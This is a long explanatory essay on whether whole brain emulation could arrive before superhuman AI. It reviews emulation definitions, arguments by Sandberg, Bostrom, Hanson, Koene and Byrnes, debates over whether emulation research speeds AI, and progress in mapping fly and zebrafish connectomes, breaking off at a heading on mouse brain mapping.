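# Whether whole brain emulation could arrive before superhuman AI

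## What whole brain emulation is and what it would mean for it to come first

Whole brain emulation, also called mind uploading, is a proposed way of making a machine mind by scanning a brain in fine detail and building a computer model that works as the brain does, for the same internal reasons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the definition that researchers in the field still use. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons. The idea matters to AI forecasters because some writers once expected a copied brain to be the first machine to match human intelligence. The alternative was AI built from scratch, which some authors call "de novo AI". Engineers design and train this kind of AI, which includes chatbots, without copying a brain.

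Neurons are brain cells that receive signals from other cells and fire a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when those signals add up to enough. They connect at tiny points of contact called synapses, and one neuron often connects to thousands of others. A spike that reaches a synapse makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire, and the strength of this effect varies between synapses. A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. It shows them only at a single moment, but brains learn by strengthening, weakening, adding and removing synapses, which is called plasticity.

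### Emulation and simulation

The word emulation comes from computing, where software on a modern machine can run a program written for an obsolete one by reproducing the old processor and memory step by step. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains and distinguished it from simulation, which matches a system's outward behaviour. An emulation reproduces the chain of causes inside the system, at some chosen level of detail, and the outward behaviour follows from that.

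*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a diary to explain the difference between a brain emulation and a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A language model trained on one person's diary may learn to write convincingly in the diarist's style and express the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none.

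Schons grants in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that the more of a person's writing and speech a language model receives, the more closely it will match that person's word choices and opinions. The difference in behaviour can therefore shrink, perhaps until friends would struggle to notice it, but the difference in mechanism stays just as large. Even specialists have not quite settled what to call these models. Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators (*How far are we from a human brain simulation*). But in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for general readers, Schons rejects that name for them because their architecture differs from the brain's.

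Sandberg and Bostrom also put the distinction into symbols. Let x(t) be the internal state of a brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. One rule, f, carries the state forward, and another, g, turns the state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model has its own state X, a rule F for updating that state, and a rule G for producing outputs from it. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, its outputs stay within a set tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's own update rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. If F is wrong and the outputs match only because of G, the model is still just a simulation.

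No model of a brain could pass a strict version of this test for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a minute difference at the start grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard: the model's error need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original brain might have done. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* gives a more practical version of the standard for the worm *C. elegans*. The model should react to a poke or a light as the living worm would, and its errors should not accumulate over time.

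### What a model must contain

The phrase "at some chosen level of detail" hides a disagreement. Some experts think that a model of neurons and synapses will do, and others that it must go down to single molecules. In the current edition of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues set a floor, which they call a minimal brain emulation. Such a model must:

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
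- follow an accurate connectome, down to the individual synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- treat each neuron at least as a "point neuron", a single unit that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold, with no account of the cell's shape;
- run at the timescale of spikes, which means milliseconds.

They count a model as covering the whole brain if it includes at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. The September 2025 edition had set the neuron threshold at 90 percent.

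A model that meets these minimum requirements is only a candidate. How closely its predictions match a living brain is measured separately, and a minimal emulation could do badly. The five requirements also leave out plasticity, so a model whose connection strengths never change, and which therefore cannot learn, could qualify. In the guide, Schons sets a higher standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. It requires connections that grow and disappear as they do in life, neurons with several compartments each, interacting systems of chemical signals such as hormones, and a virtual body for the brain to control. No existing model of any animal meets this standard.

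Building a whole brain emulation involves three steps. Researchers record activity in a living brain, using electrodes or microscopes that show neurons lighting up as they fire. They map the wiring of a dead brain by fixing the tissue chemically, imaging it at very high magnification, and tracing every neuron through the images. Then they build a model in which each digital neuron is a set of equations with adjustable numbers, hundreds of them even for a simple neuron with a few synapses. The wiring map determines which digital neurons connect. Researchers tune the numbers until the model behaves like the recorded neurons, setting aside some recordings to test it. Because mapping destroys the brain, researchers who want both kinds of data from the same animal must finish recording first.

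The three jobs are the same for a worm and for a person, but the scale is very different. Zanichelli and colleagues give these approximate figures:

| Animal | Neurons | Increase over the row above | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | | 0.002 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 500 times | 0.04 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 times | 420–460 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,200 times | 1–1.5 million |

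Counts of a fly's neurons depend on how much of the animal a map includes. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* gives over 166,000 neurons for a male fly, in the brain and the rest of the central nervous system. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's but takes up roughly 30 million times the space, and a scan has to cover all of it.

### What "first" could mean

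Superhuman AI is AI that does better than the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Forecasters use several milestones on the way to it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts, includes two. The first, "Automated Coder", is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The later one, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is nearly the same as superhuman AI, but the threshold is slightly lower because the AI only has to match the experts.

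A successful emulation of an ordinary person would be as clever as that person, not superhuman. It could outdo experts only by some further means, such as running faster than a living brain or running as many copies at once. Emulation therefore requires only human-level ability, while superhuman AI requires more, which ought to make emulation more likely to come first. How much more likely depends on what people are prepared to call a human emulation.

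Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible levels of success, and two of them matter most for the question of whose brain is emulated. The lower is a species generic emulation, which shows the full range of typically human behaviour and can learn as humans do. Researchers could assemble it from data on many individuals, and it copies nobody in particular. The higher is an individual emulation, which is an upload in the proper sense. It must resemble one particular brain more than any other and keep most of that brain's memories and skills. If the original was an animal, people who knew the animal should be able to recognise it in the emulation.

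An upload needs a scan of the specific brain it copies. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, most differences between individuals are in the brain's wiring, so even a perfect general theory of neurons would not be enough to reproduce a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom treat whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original as separate levels of emulation, and they set both questions aside.

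Economists and AI forecasters may care more about another level of success, which Sandberg and Bostrom call social role-fit, where the emulation can do everything required by some job that humans normally do. The interviewer in *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2014) chose this meaning to keep consciousness and identity out of the conversation. The criterion is still demanding, because an emulation that could not learn anything new could do few jobs.

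How long the emulation runs also matters. A frozen model can respond to what is in front of it but forms no new memories, and the LessWrong essay estimates that its behaviour might stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on a scale of learning that goes from seconds through days to years. Ten seconds could be very useful to a neuroscientist studying how a brain recognises a face, but an employer would want an emulation that works for years.

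Published forecasts do not always make clear which of these they describe. The LessWrong essay interprets Schons's forecast for a human emulation as describing a generic brain with frozen connections. Schons might disagree, since *Building Brains on a Computer* includes plasticity among the components any viable emulation needs. If the essay is right, though, a learning emulation or an upload would come later than Schons's date.

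An emulation's speed also matters. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to run slower or faster than the original brain. The nearest thing so far to a model of a human brain ran much slower. Schons reports that in 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so simulating about five minutes of biological time took about ten hours. At that rate, an eight-hour working day would take 40 days, and a year of mental life would take 120 years. An emulation this slow would be hard to employ. It would also be hard to check, because nobody could wait to see whether it stayed sane and recognisable over a decade of its own time.

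The Fudan model is not an emulation, whatever its size, because it fails the second requirement for a minimal brain emulation. Its makers had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan. To fit the model on the machine, they also cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain.

Some people make looser claims than this. In September 2026, after the release of the male fly connectome, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing video games, and some viewers worried that the flies might be suffering. Mineault (2026) answered in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the best-known one said it had been fitted to a single piece of music and failed on others.

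Which comes first depends on these choices. If any computer model with as many neurons as a human brain counts as an emulation, and the comparison is with superhuman AI, then emulation came first, by 2024 at the latest. If the emulation has to be an upload that learns for years, and the AI need only surpass humans in many cognitive tasks, then AI built from scratch came first, since language models had done that by 2025, according to Schons's guide. A generic human emulation that meets the minimal criteria but runs slowly, without learning, for a few minutes is a harder case. It would be a major achievement for neuroscience, but it could arrive well before an emulation that could do anyone's job.

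To fulfill the old expectation that a copied brain would be the first machine to do what people do, an emulation would have to learn, remain stable for years and run at close to natural speed before AI built from scratch could do the same work. People who hope to be uploaded also need an emulation that learns and lasts, but it has to be of their own brain, because an early generic one would carry none of their memories. They could accept a slower emulation, and they could wait until after superhuman AI if they or their preserved brains lasted that long.

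## The argument that emulation would arrive before AI, and the main objection

People who expected emulation to come first were comparing copying an existing mind with designing a new one. Sandberg and Bostrom gave the fullest account of how a mind might be copied in their 2008 report, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave the best-known reasons for thinking that designing a mind would be slow.

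### Copying without understanding

The argument starts from the fact that human brains already have whatever intelligence requires. Sandberg and Bostrom could therefore take it as settled that a machine of the right kind is possible, and ask only whether engineers could build an equivalent of the brain at an affordable cost. AI designers had no such assurance in 2008, when any given program might have lacked something essential without anyone knowing what it was.

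The next step in the argument is that emulating a brain does not require knowing how thinking works. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing why a patch of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is organised as it is from knowing how it is organised and how it responds to signals. An emulation needs only the second kind of knowledge, in the form of a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Similarly, someone can run a program that factors large numbers without knowing any of the mathematics. If rhythms of firing across the cortex matter for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce them whether or not its builders know what they are for.

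This step depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. It holds if, below some level of detail, the finer workings don't affect behaviour. Computers have this property, since their logic does not depend on the path of each electron. Turbulent fluids lack it, and nobody can predict their large movements without modelling the small ones. If brains are like fluids in this respect, emulation is probably hopeless.

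If brains do have such a level, a team that understood the brain poorly could make up for some of its ignorance with a bigger computer. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of modelling, from abstract mental modules down to quantum interactions. Modelling at a lower level takes less understanding of what the parts do but more computation. Most people at the workshop guessed that an intermediate level would be enough, between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside small compartments of each cell.

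Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation had a well-defined goal that existing tools could reach if they kept improving, while AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". They estimated that the amount of memory a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 4.8 years, and the amount of processing power grew tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. If that trend continued, an emulation that needed ten times more computation than expected would be delayed by about five years, and one that needed a thousand times more would be delayed by only about fifteen.

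The other tools attracted less money. Buyers of games and business machines pay for faster computers whether or not anyone wants an emulation, while research grants fund better microscopes in smaller and less dependable amounts. Some necessary tools, such as equipment for handling vast numbers of tissue blocks or software that works out a synapse's properties from its image, had almost no customers outside emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom called progress on them the hardest to forecast. The reassuring trend in computing power therefore applied only to running a finished model.

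They nevertheless concluded that computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back, and that an attempt on an invertebrate could begin immediately. They estimated that the computers of 2008 could already emulate a fruit fly's brain. Eighteen years later, nobody has faithfully emulated a fly or anything simpler, so computing power cannot have been the main obstacle, at least for small animals.

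### Hanson's case for slow AI

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society in which emulations, or "ems", arrive before AI built from scratch. That premise requires AI to progress slowly. In a talk about the book, Hanson described asking researchers with at least 20 years in the field how much of the distance to human ability AI had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent and reported no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

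Experience had also made Hanson wary of impressive demonstrations. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an article from the early years of large language models, he recalled giving up graduate study in physics in 1983 because new AI programs had convinced him that machines would soon out-think people. He spent nine years in AI research and decided that he had been quite wrong. Similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. He preferred to watch what the economy pays for. Human workers earn far more than machines, machines more than computers, and computers far more than AI. He would start to worry when AI's share of earnings became large.

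In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argued more generally that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements and a few bigger ones, so human-level AI is unlikely to come from a single great discovery. Since nobody has a good sense of how much work remains, he thought people have little reason to believe they are five years from finishing when they might equally be only halfway there. He also distrusted researchers' forecasts because the dates change with the wording of the question. For example, asking when most people will lose their jobs produces a different answer from asking about human-level AI.

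This reasoning does not apply to emulation if Sandberg and Bostrom are right that a brain can be copied without understanding how it thinks. Researchers could then emulate a brain without waiting for many small improvements in the theory of thinking.

Hanson was mainly interested in what would happen after emulation arrived. A typical factory produces, within a few months, goods worth as much as the factory cost to build. If factories could make everything that factories need, the economy could double every few months. But factories need workers, and human populations take decades to double. Emulations would remove that limit, because their owners could copy a trained worker as easily as any other software. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, so doubling every three months would be sixty times faster. Hanson expects the same boom from any human-level AI that is as cheap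 to hire as a person. He cares which arrives first because he thinks an economy of emulations would contain more of what most people regard as human value.

In *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson answers the objection that fast emulations would invent AI from scratch and quickly end their own era. A million emulations, each running a million times faster than a person, could do the work of a trillion people, but the emulation economy would have to grow enormously before it could devote that much labor to AI research. Fast emulations would also speed up most other kinds of innovation, so AI would gain only modestly on the economy as a whole. A whole era of emulations could therefore pass before AI arrives.

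Even after GPT-3 appeared, Hanson still guessed that emulations were "a bit more likely" than systems based on language models to reach human level first, though he thought either was more than a century away.

### Koene's hedge

Randal Koene, a computational neuroscientist who co-founded the Carboncopies Foundation to promote emulation, makes a more modest argument that does not depend on AI progress being slow. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024), he asks what happens if the current rush towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) stalls before reaching it. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.

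He starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought AGI would most likely arrive within the decade. Aschenbrenner measured AI's progress by effective computing power, which rises with spending, better chips and better algorithms. He expected it to grow by about five orders of magnitude in four years and more than ten over the decade. Ordinary improvement in chips had given at most one and a half per decade.

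Much of this growth can happen only once. Companies can increase spending on a computing cluster from millions of dollars to somewhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion, but after that their spending can't grow much faster than the economy. They can redesign chips for AI, but the easy gains end once the chips are fully specialised. Most of the talented people who might work on algorithms will already be doing so. If AGI has not appeared by then, it may be a long way off.

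Koene argues that if a trillion-dollar cluster still does not produce AGI, continuing to scale up will probably cost more than hiring human researchers. Progress will then depend on new ideas about algorithms, which he thinks may well have to come from the human brain. He wants emulation rather than just more neuroscience because he suspects that the brain's abilities come from several different learning methods working together. Emulating real circuits from one scanned brain would let researchers follow a thought from beginning to end and test what causes what.

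Emulation research would be a hedge against the failure of today's AI methods, and the benefit Koene describes is better algorithms for AI. If it worked as he hopes, the first human-level machine might well be an AI built with lessons from that research rather than an emulation.

### Why brain-like AI might come first

That is also the main objection to the emulation-first argument. Bostrom, who had co-written the 2008 report, became the objection's best-known advocate. He made the case in *Superintelligence* (2014) and more briefly in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for The Conversation. He still held that emulation needs sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. However, he thought researchers would produce a crude emulation, a distorted and only partly human mind, before a faithful one. Even before the crude version, he thought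 their work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI", which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing all of its biology or copying a particular person.

Sandberg and Bostrom had partly conceded this in 2008. They wrote that reaching a high-level understanding of the brain would probably lead to AI, and that partial success might help too, for example if researchers could efficiently simulate the cortex's small circuits and learning rules as a general learning system.

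Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, goes further and doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without understanding how it works. His *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading* uses cases from biology to challenge a view he associates with Hanson, among others. On that view, researchers can measure how each neuron turns inputs into outputs, record which neurons connect, and run the result on a computer.

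One example concerns oxytocin, a hormone that makes a nursing mother's milk flow. During suckling, the neurons that release it fire together in bursts every few minutes. This behaviour is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to build a model in which the bursts emerge from the properties of individual neurons, even though these cells are unusually easy to study and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to reproduce. In the model that eventually worked, the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as receiving signals.

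Animals learn to avoid a new food if they feel sick some hours after eating it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes. Certain neurons appear to bridge the gap with molecular changes that begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste and last for three to eight hours. A laboratory that assumed these neurons respond only to the last few seconds of input could not make sense of its data.

Byrnes also questions whether copying the brain would take less work than understanding it. Copying looks attractive if the brain has a few kinds of parts combined in a great many ways, because researchers then have to characterise only those few kinds. But he suspects that there are about as many strange kinds of low-level parts as there are working circuits to understand. He estimates that there are no more than a few thousand circuits, since humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must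 specify the whole body as well as the brain's basic design.

The same arithmetic suggests why understanding the brain would favour AI. The brain's basic design has to fit in the genes, while one person's memories and skills are spread over more than a hundred trillion synapses. A company building an intelligent machine needs something like the design and can train it on new data, but an upload also requires the contents of the synapses. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, also by Byrnes, argues that engineers can copy the brain's high-level algorithms and ignore low-level details such as spikes. They can also fill gaps with ordinary software, which would spoil a copy of a person.

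Koene has moved part of the way towards this view. In a podcast interview he recalled once stressing that emulators need to know only the underlying mechanisms, an idea he called "a bit naïve". It assumes that researchers have collected the right data, turned them into the right settings and chosen the right model, all of which need testing. Someone who has built a model of a hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, cannot tell whether it works without knowing what a hippocampus does. Koene still holds that researchers can copy a person without understanding that particular person. They must learn a great deal about human brains in general, and the scan supplies the individual details.

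A commenter on Byrnes's post, who had discussed the idea with others at a workshop on emulation, proposed a way to avoid both copying the brain and understanding its low-level neuroscience. Researchers would fill a mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors, record everything the animal does, and train an artificial neural network to control a virtual mouse in the same way. The commenter argued that, with enough data, the network would recover part of the structure that produced the behaviour, but recovering only part of it is not enough. Unless someone shows that the network's internal workings match the mouse's, the result is a simulation. To make that comparison, researchers would need much of the neuroscience they had hoped to avoid.

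### Does emulation research speed up AI?

Some people want emulation to come first because they fear that AI more capable than humans could escape human control. Byrnes says he would like a copy of a kind and clever person that runs perfectly and that nobody can alter. Society could then run many such copies at high speed and have them work out how to build AI safely. He does not expect to get one, because researchers could modify any copy they understood. Once the knowledge spread, he thinks, the period with uploads but without brain-like AI would last a couple of years at most.

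*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes that emulation research does harm, though it grants that a true human emulation would be very valuable. It argues that researchers will learn to reproduce parts of the brain long before they can reproduce all of it, and that AI developers are better placed than anyone to exploit the parts. On this account, solving nearly all of the problem would be good, but solving anything from 5 to 95 percent would be bad, and a real project will most likely stop somewhere in that range.

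The essay also rejects two obvious remedies. Secrecy is unlikely to last through a project that needs so many people for so many years. Leaving out the slow molecular changes behind learning would keep the most dangerous knowledge from AI developers, but the resulting model would be frozen and of little help to anyone. Filling the gaps with machine learning makes matters worse, because training can make a model more capable without making it more human.

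Emulation's supporters openly hope for part of what this worry describes. Schons values accurate brain models as a tool for studying nature's solutions to computational problems, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding according to the LessWrong essay, is collecting brain data at several scales to try to discover the brain's core algorithm.

Byrnes, replying to the essay, mostly agreed but made an exception for mapping whole brains. He thinks such a map would give only indirect evidence of how the cortex learns, since it would mainly show what one brain has learned, but would reveal much more about the hypothalamus and brainstem. He believes these regions contain the circuits behind drives such as compassion, and he wants researchers to understand those circuits before anyone builds a machine that learns as the cortex does. In *The technological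 landscape*, Eth argues that nanoscale probes for recording neurons could improve safety by favouring emulation over brain-like AI.

Bostrom left the question more open. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his book, he thought emulations would probably make the first arrival of machine intelligence less risky. But AI built from scratch might follow, and society would then face a second transition with its own dangers. He thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for people who are pessimistic about controlling AI and not very worried about the second transition or the spillover into brain-like AI.

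A LessWrong user called djbinder has tried to put a number on the spillover, in the 2026 essay on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition. The calculation multiplies two shares:

time gained per year of AI progress = (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × (the project's share of relevant neuroscience)

To estimate the first share, djbinder listed 20 major advances in deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Neuroscience directly led to two of them, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks that recognise images. Five had a weak connection to neuroscience, and 13, including the transformer design that modern language models use, had none. Also considering neuroscience's small share of research spending, djbinder estimated 3 percent. For the second share, $100 million is about 7 percent of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience.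 Multiplying the two shares gives 0.21 percent of a year, or a little under one day. The low and high cases give about five hours and four days.

The estimate is reassuring about an ordinary grant, but it bears less on the net-harm argument, which concerns a project that comes close to success. Supporters of that argument already accept that AI has gained few useful ideas from neuroscience so far, and they think this is because neuroscience has not got far enough. An average over past discoveries doesn't show what would follow from a breakthrough nobody has made. The estimate does include a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that advances AI by five years, and even then $100 million of research advances AI by only a few days. But this assumes that emulation research is no more likely per dollar than other neuroscience to make that discovery, and a project designed to uncover the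 brain's learning rules might well be more likely to make it.

### Both arguments after the rise of language models

Engineers built today's leading AI without a map of any brain. They trained very large artificial neural networks on text, images and other data, adjusting the strengths of the networks' connections to improve their predictions.

The 2008 claim that AI lacks a measure of progress no longer holds. Aschenbrenner measured progress in powers of ten of effective computing power, and since 2020 developers have had scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's performance to the data and computing power used in training. Scaling laws do not show how many powers of ten AGI needs, but they gave AI a trend to extrapolate, which had seemed to be an advantage of emulation.

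Nobody has made a faithful copy of a brain, so the claim that emulation does not require understanding thought is still untested. Even if it is true, it is no longer a good reason to expect emulation before AI. Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted emulation with a kind of AI whose designers would have to work out how intelligence operates. The engineers who trained language models did not have to do this, because they also used computing power to make up for missing theory, and they did not need to scan a brain first.

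Cheaper computing also helped AI sooner because each increase in computing power produced a somewhat better AI system that companies could sell, and the income paid for the next one. A partial brain scan has no comparable market. Sandberg and Bostrom wondered when the promise of emulation would become clear enough to attract major investors. djbinder estimates that the world now spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, while fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation.

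Hanson's forecast of two to four centuries assumed a steady rate of progress, and that rate did not last. His view of innovation as an accumulation of small improvements may hold up better than his dates. Besides the famous advances, djbinder credits much of the past decade's progress to roughly this kind of improvement, such as better training recipes and cleaner data. Hanson's mistake was to infer from gradual progress that the goal was far off. As he would point out, AI's share of the world's income is probably still small, but income measures how widely employers use a technology, which can lag well behind what the technology can do.

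The objection from brain-like AI was right about emulation, but it depended on a step that did not happen. Bostrom expected work on emulation to contribute to AI, but it has contributed almost nothing. Of the routes he listed in 2014, the closest to what happened is the one he called brute force, in which massive hardware substitutes for insight. This does not affect Byrnes and Koene's point about testing an emulation, which is about the difficulty of copying a brain and would hold even if AI did not exist.

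Byrnes himself doubts that language models will lead to AGI. If he is right, it is still an open question whether brain-like AI or emulation will come first, and Koene's hedge starts to be useful. Both depend on the present growth ending. Koene wrote in June 2024 that the outcome would be clear within a few years, and the growth has continued so far. In one forecast that djbinder uses, the world's stock of AI chips more than doubles during 2026.

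## The brains mapped so far

The largest brain that anyone has mapped completely, down to individual synapses, is the fruit fly's, which is about three-quarters of a millimetre wide. In mammals, researchers have mapped samples of roughly a cubic millimetre from one mouse and one person, and have checked only a small fraction of the neurons in either. They also have a draft map of a young zebrafish's brain, which has about as many neurons as a fly's.

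Of the three jobs in building an emulation, mapping has the clearest record of progress, since anyone can count the neurons.

### Turning a fly's brain into a map

The first step is to preserve the tissue. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* describes how researchers removed the brain, neck and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) from a five-day-old male fly in one piece, which took many attempts because the neck is fragile. They soaked the tissue for two hours in formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde to hold its structure in place, then stained it with compounds of osmium, uranium and lead. These heavy metals collect in cell membranes and scatter electrons, so the outlines of the cells look dark under an electron microscope.

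After staining, researchers remove the water, set the tissue in resin and slice it. Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues used a diamond knife to cut a female fly's brain into 7,062 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, or roughly a two-thousandth of the width of a human hair (*A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, 2018). In thicker slices, the finest branches of neighbouring neurons would blur together.

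Electron microscopes then photograph the slices. Zheng and colleagues worked at 4 nanometres per pixel, at which each camera captured a patch only 8 micrometres across. They therefore built faster cameras and a faster stage to move the sample, which cut the time per slice to under seven minutes. They imaged all but 12 slices and took about 21 million pictures, totalling 106 terabytes.

Software then stitches the pictures of each slice together and lines the slices up, so that a branch leaving one slice continues in the next. Folds, debris and lost pictures leave gaps. About 3 percent of the camera images are missing from the finished stack.

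*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) mapped the male fly while avoiding most of the thin slicing. A beam of ions shaved 8 nanometres at a time off the surface of the tissue, and a microscope imaged each fresh surface. The resulting 3D image is equally sharp in all three directions, but it took seven machines 13 months to produce.

The next step is segmentation, in which software traces each neuron through the stack. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes Google's method, an artificial neural network that starts at a single pixel and spreads to the other pixels of the same object. Segmentation software makes two kinds of mistake, breaking one neuron into several pieces and fusing parts of different neurons into one.

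People then correct these mistakes, which is called proofreading. For the female fly, they used FlyWire, an online project that let many people edit the same reconstruction. Laboratories first proofread the neurons they studied, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge later did most of the rest with help from volunteers. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, estimate that this took 33 person-years. When they proofread 826 of the neurons again, the old and new versions agreed to 99.2 percent by volume.

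Finally, software finds the synapses in the images and identifies the sending and receiving sides of each. One sending site in a fly usually faces several receiving sites, and FlyWire counts each pair as a separate synapse, which gives about 130 million synapses in the fly's brain. Researchers match both sides of each synapse to the proofread neurons to produce a connectome. Software can also predict from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and this usually indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it contacts.

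### From the worm to the fly

Researchers at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge reported the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. It had 302 neurons and roughly 10,000 synapses. According to the LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, the first insect connectome came in 2023, when researchers mapped the brain of a fruit fly larva with about 3,000 neurons. The adult female fly's brain followed in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons, about 46 times as many.

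Progress sped up because computers took over most of the tracing. Google's team produced an automatic reconstruction of a female fly's brain in 2019, but it contained too many errors to serve as a finished map. In 2020 Google and its partners released a proofread map of about half of another female's brain, which researchers call the hemibrain.

Even the finished FlyWire map is missing many connections. Dorkenwald and colleagues attached 94 percent of the sending sides of synapses to a proofread neuron, but only 45 percent of the receiving sides. Most receiving sides are on tiny twigs, and proofreaders did not reattach every twig that segmentation had cut off, so both sides are known for only 54.5 million of the 130 million synapses.

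The map is still useful because neurons in a fly often connect through many synapses, sometimes more than a hundred. Losing half of these would weaken a strong connection on the map without erasing it. To screen out false detections, Dorkenwald and colleagues counted two neurons as connected only if they shared at least five synapses, which left 2.7 million connections. This threshold also removes any real connections with fewer than five synapses. The map also leaves out electrical synapses, where current passes directly from one neuron to another, because the images are not sharp enough to identify them.

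Berg and colleagues released the male fly's map as a preprint in October 2025. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, the final version, appeared in *Cell* on 3 September 2026. The map covers 166,691 neurons in the brain and nerve cord and took about 44 person-years to proofread. Because the neck survived intact, researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs within one animal. This would help anyone trying to make an emulated fly control a virtual body.

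The male map has the same main weakness as the female one. Its software detected 312 million receiving sites, but roughly one in five of these was probably false, and it missed about one in five real ones. Berg and colleagues argue that the fairest measure of completeness is the share of synapses with a proofread neuron at both ends, which is 40 percent for the male fly, or about 125 million synapses.

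The catalogue of neuron types is more settled. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 percent of the male's neurons to a type in at least one earlier map. To do so, they had to revise about 4 percent of FlyWire's neurons, whereas researchers who had earlier compared FlyWire with the hemibrain had to revise over 44 percent of the types. Researchers seem close to agreeing on a list of the fly's neuron types, which a generic emulation would need.

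### A fish recorded before it was sliced

Nobody recorded neural activity in these female and male flies while they were alive, so modellers who use the maps have to take activity data from other flies and assume that corresponding neurons behave alike. In larval zebrafish, researchers can record and map the same brain. The animal is transparent, so they can record neurons throughout the living brain with a microscope, and it is small enough to slice whole afterwards.

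Two zebrafish datasets now exist. The first, *Fish1* (2025), covers the brain and the front of the spinal cord of a seven-day-old fish. It contains more than 180,000 cell bodies and 30 million synapses. Fluorescent labels mark more than 40,000 neurons as excitatory or inhibitory, so researchers do not have to infer this from the cells' appearance. The images and automatic tracing cover the whole brain, but the developers still rely on other researchers to help reconstruct its circuits.

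The second dataset, *Fish Fire&Wire*, combines wiring and activity from one six-day-old fish with about 140,000 neurons. It is a joint project of the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Harvard and Google. The researchers recorded the fish's brain as it responded to moving scenes, flashes of light and sudden darkness, swam towards light, and became passive when swimming did not move it forward (Chen, 2026, *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain*). They then sliced the same brain and matched the recordings to the wiring for a majority of the neurons.

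Proofreading this fish will take about 35 person-years. Janelia planned to release a fairly complete draft by the end of July 2026, and Januszewski and Jain reported on 3 September that the team had released a preliminary version. Laboratories must apply for access to the current snapshot and agree not to submit papers based on it before December 2027.

The fish is useful for emulation because a modeller can build a network from one animal's wiring and test it against the same animal's activity. It is also a vertebrate, and its brain is organised more like a human's than a fly's is. It has no more neurons than a fly, so mapping it did not set a new size record.

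### A cubic millimetre of mouse brain

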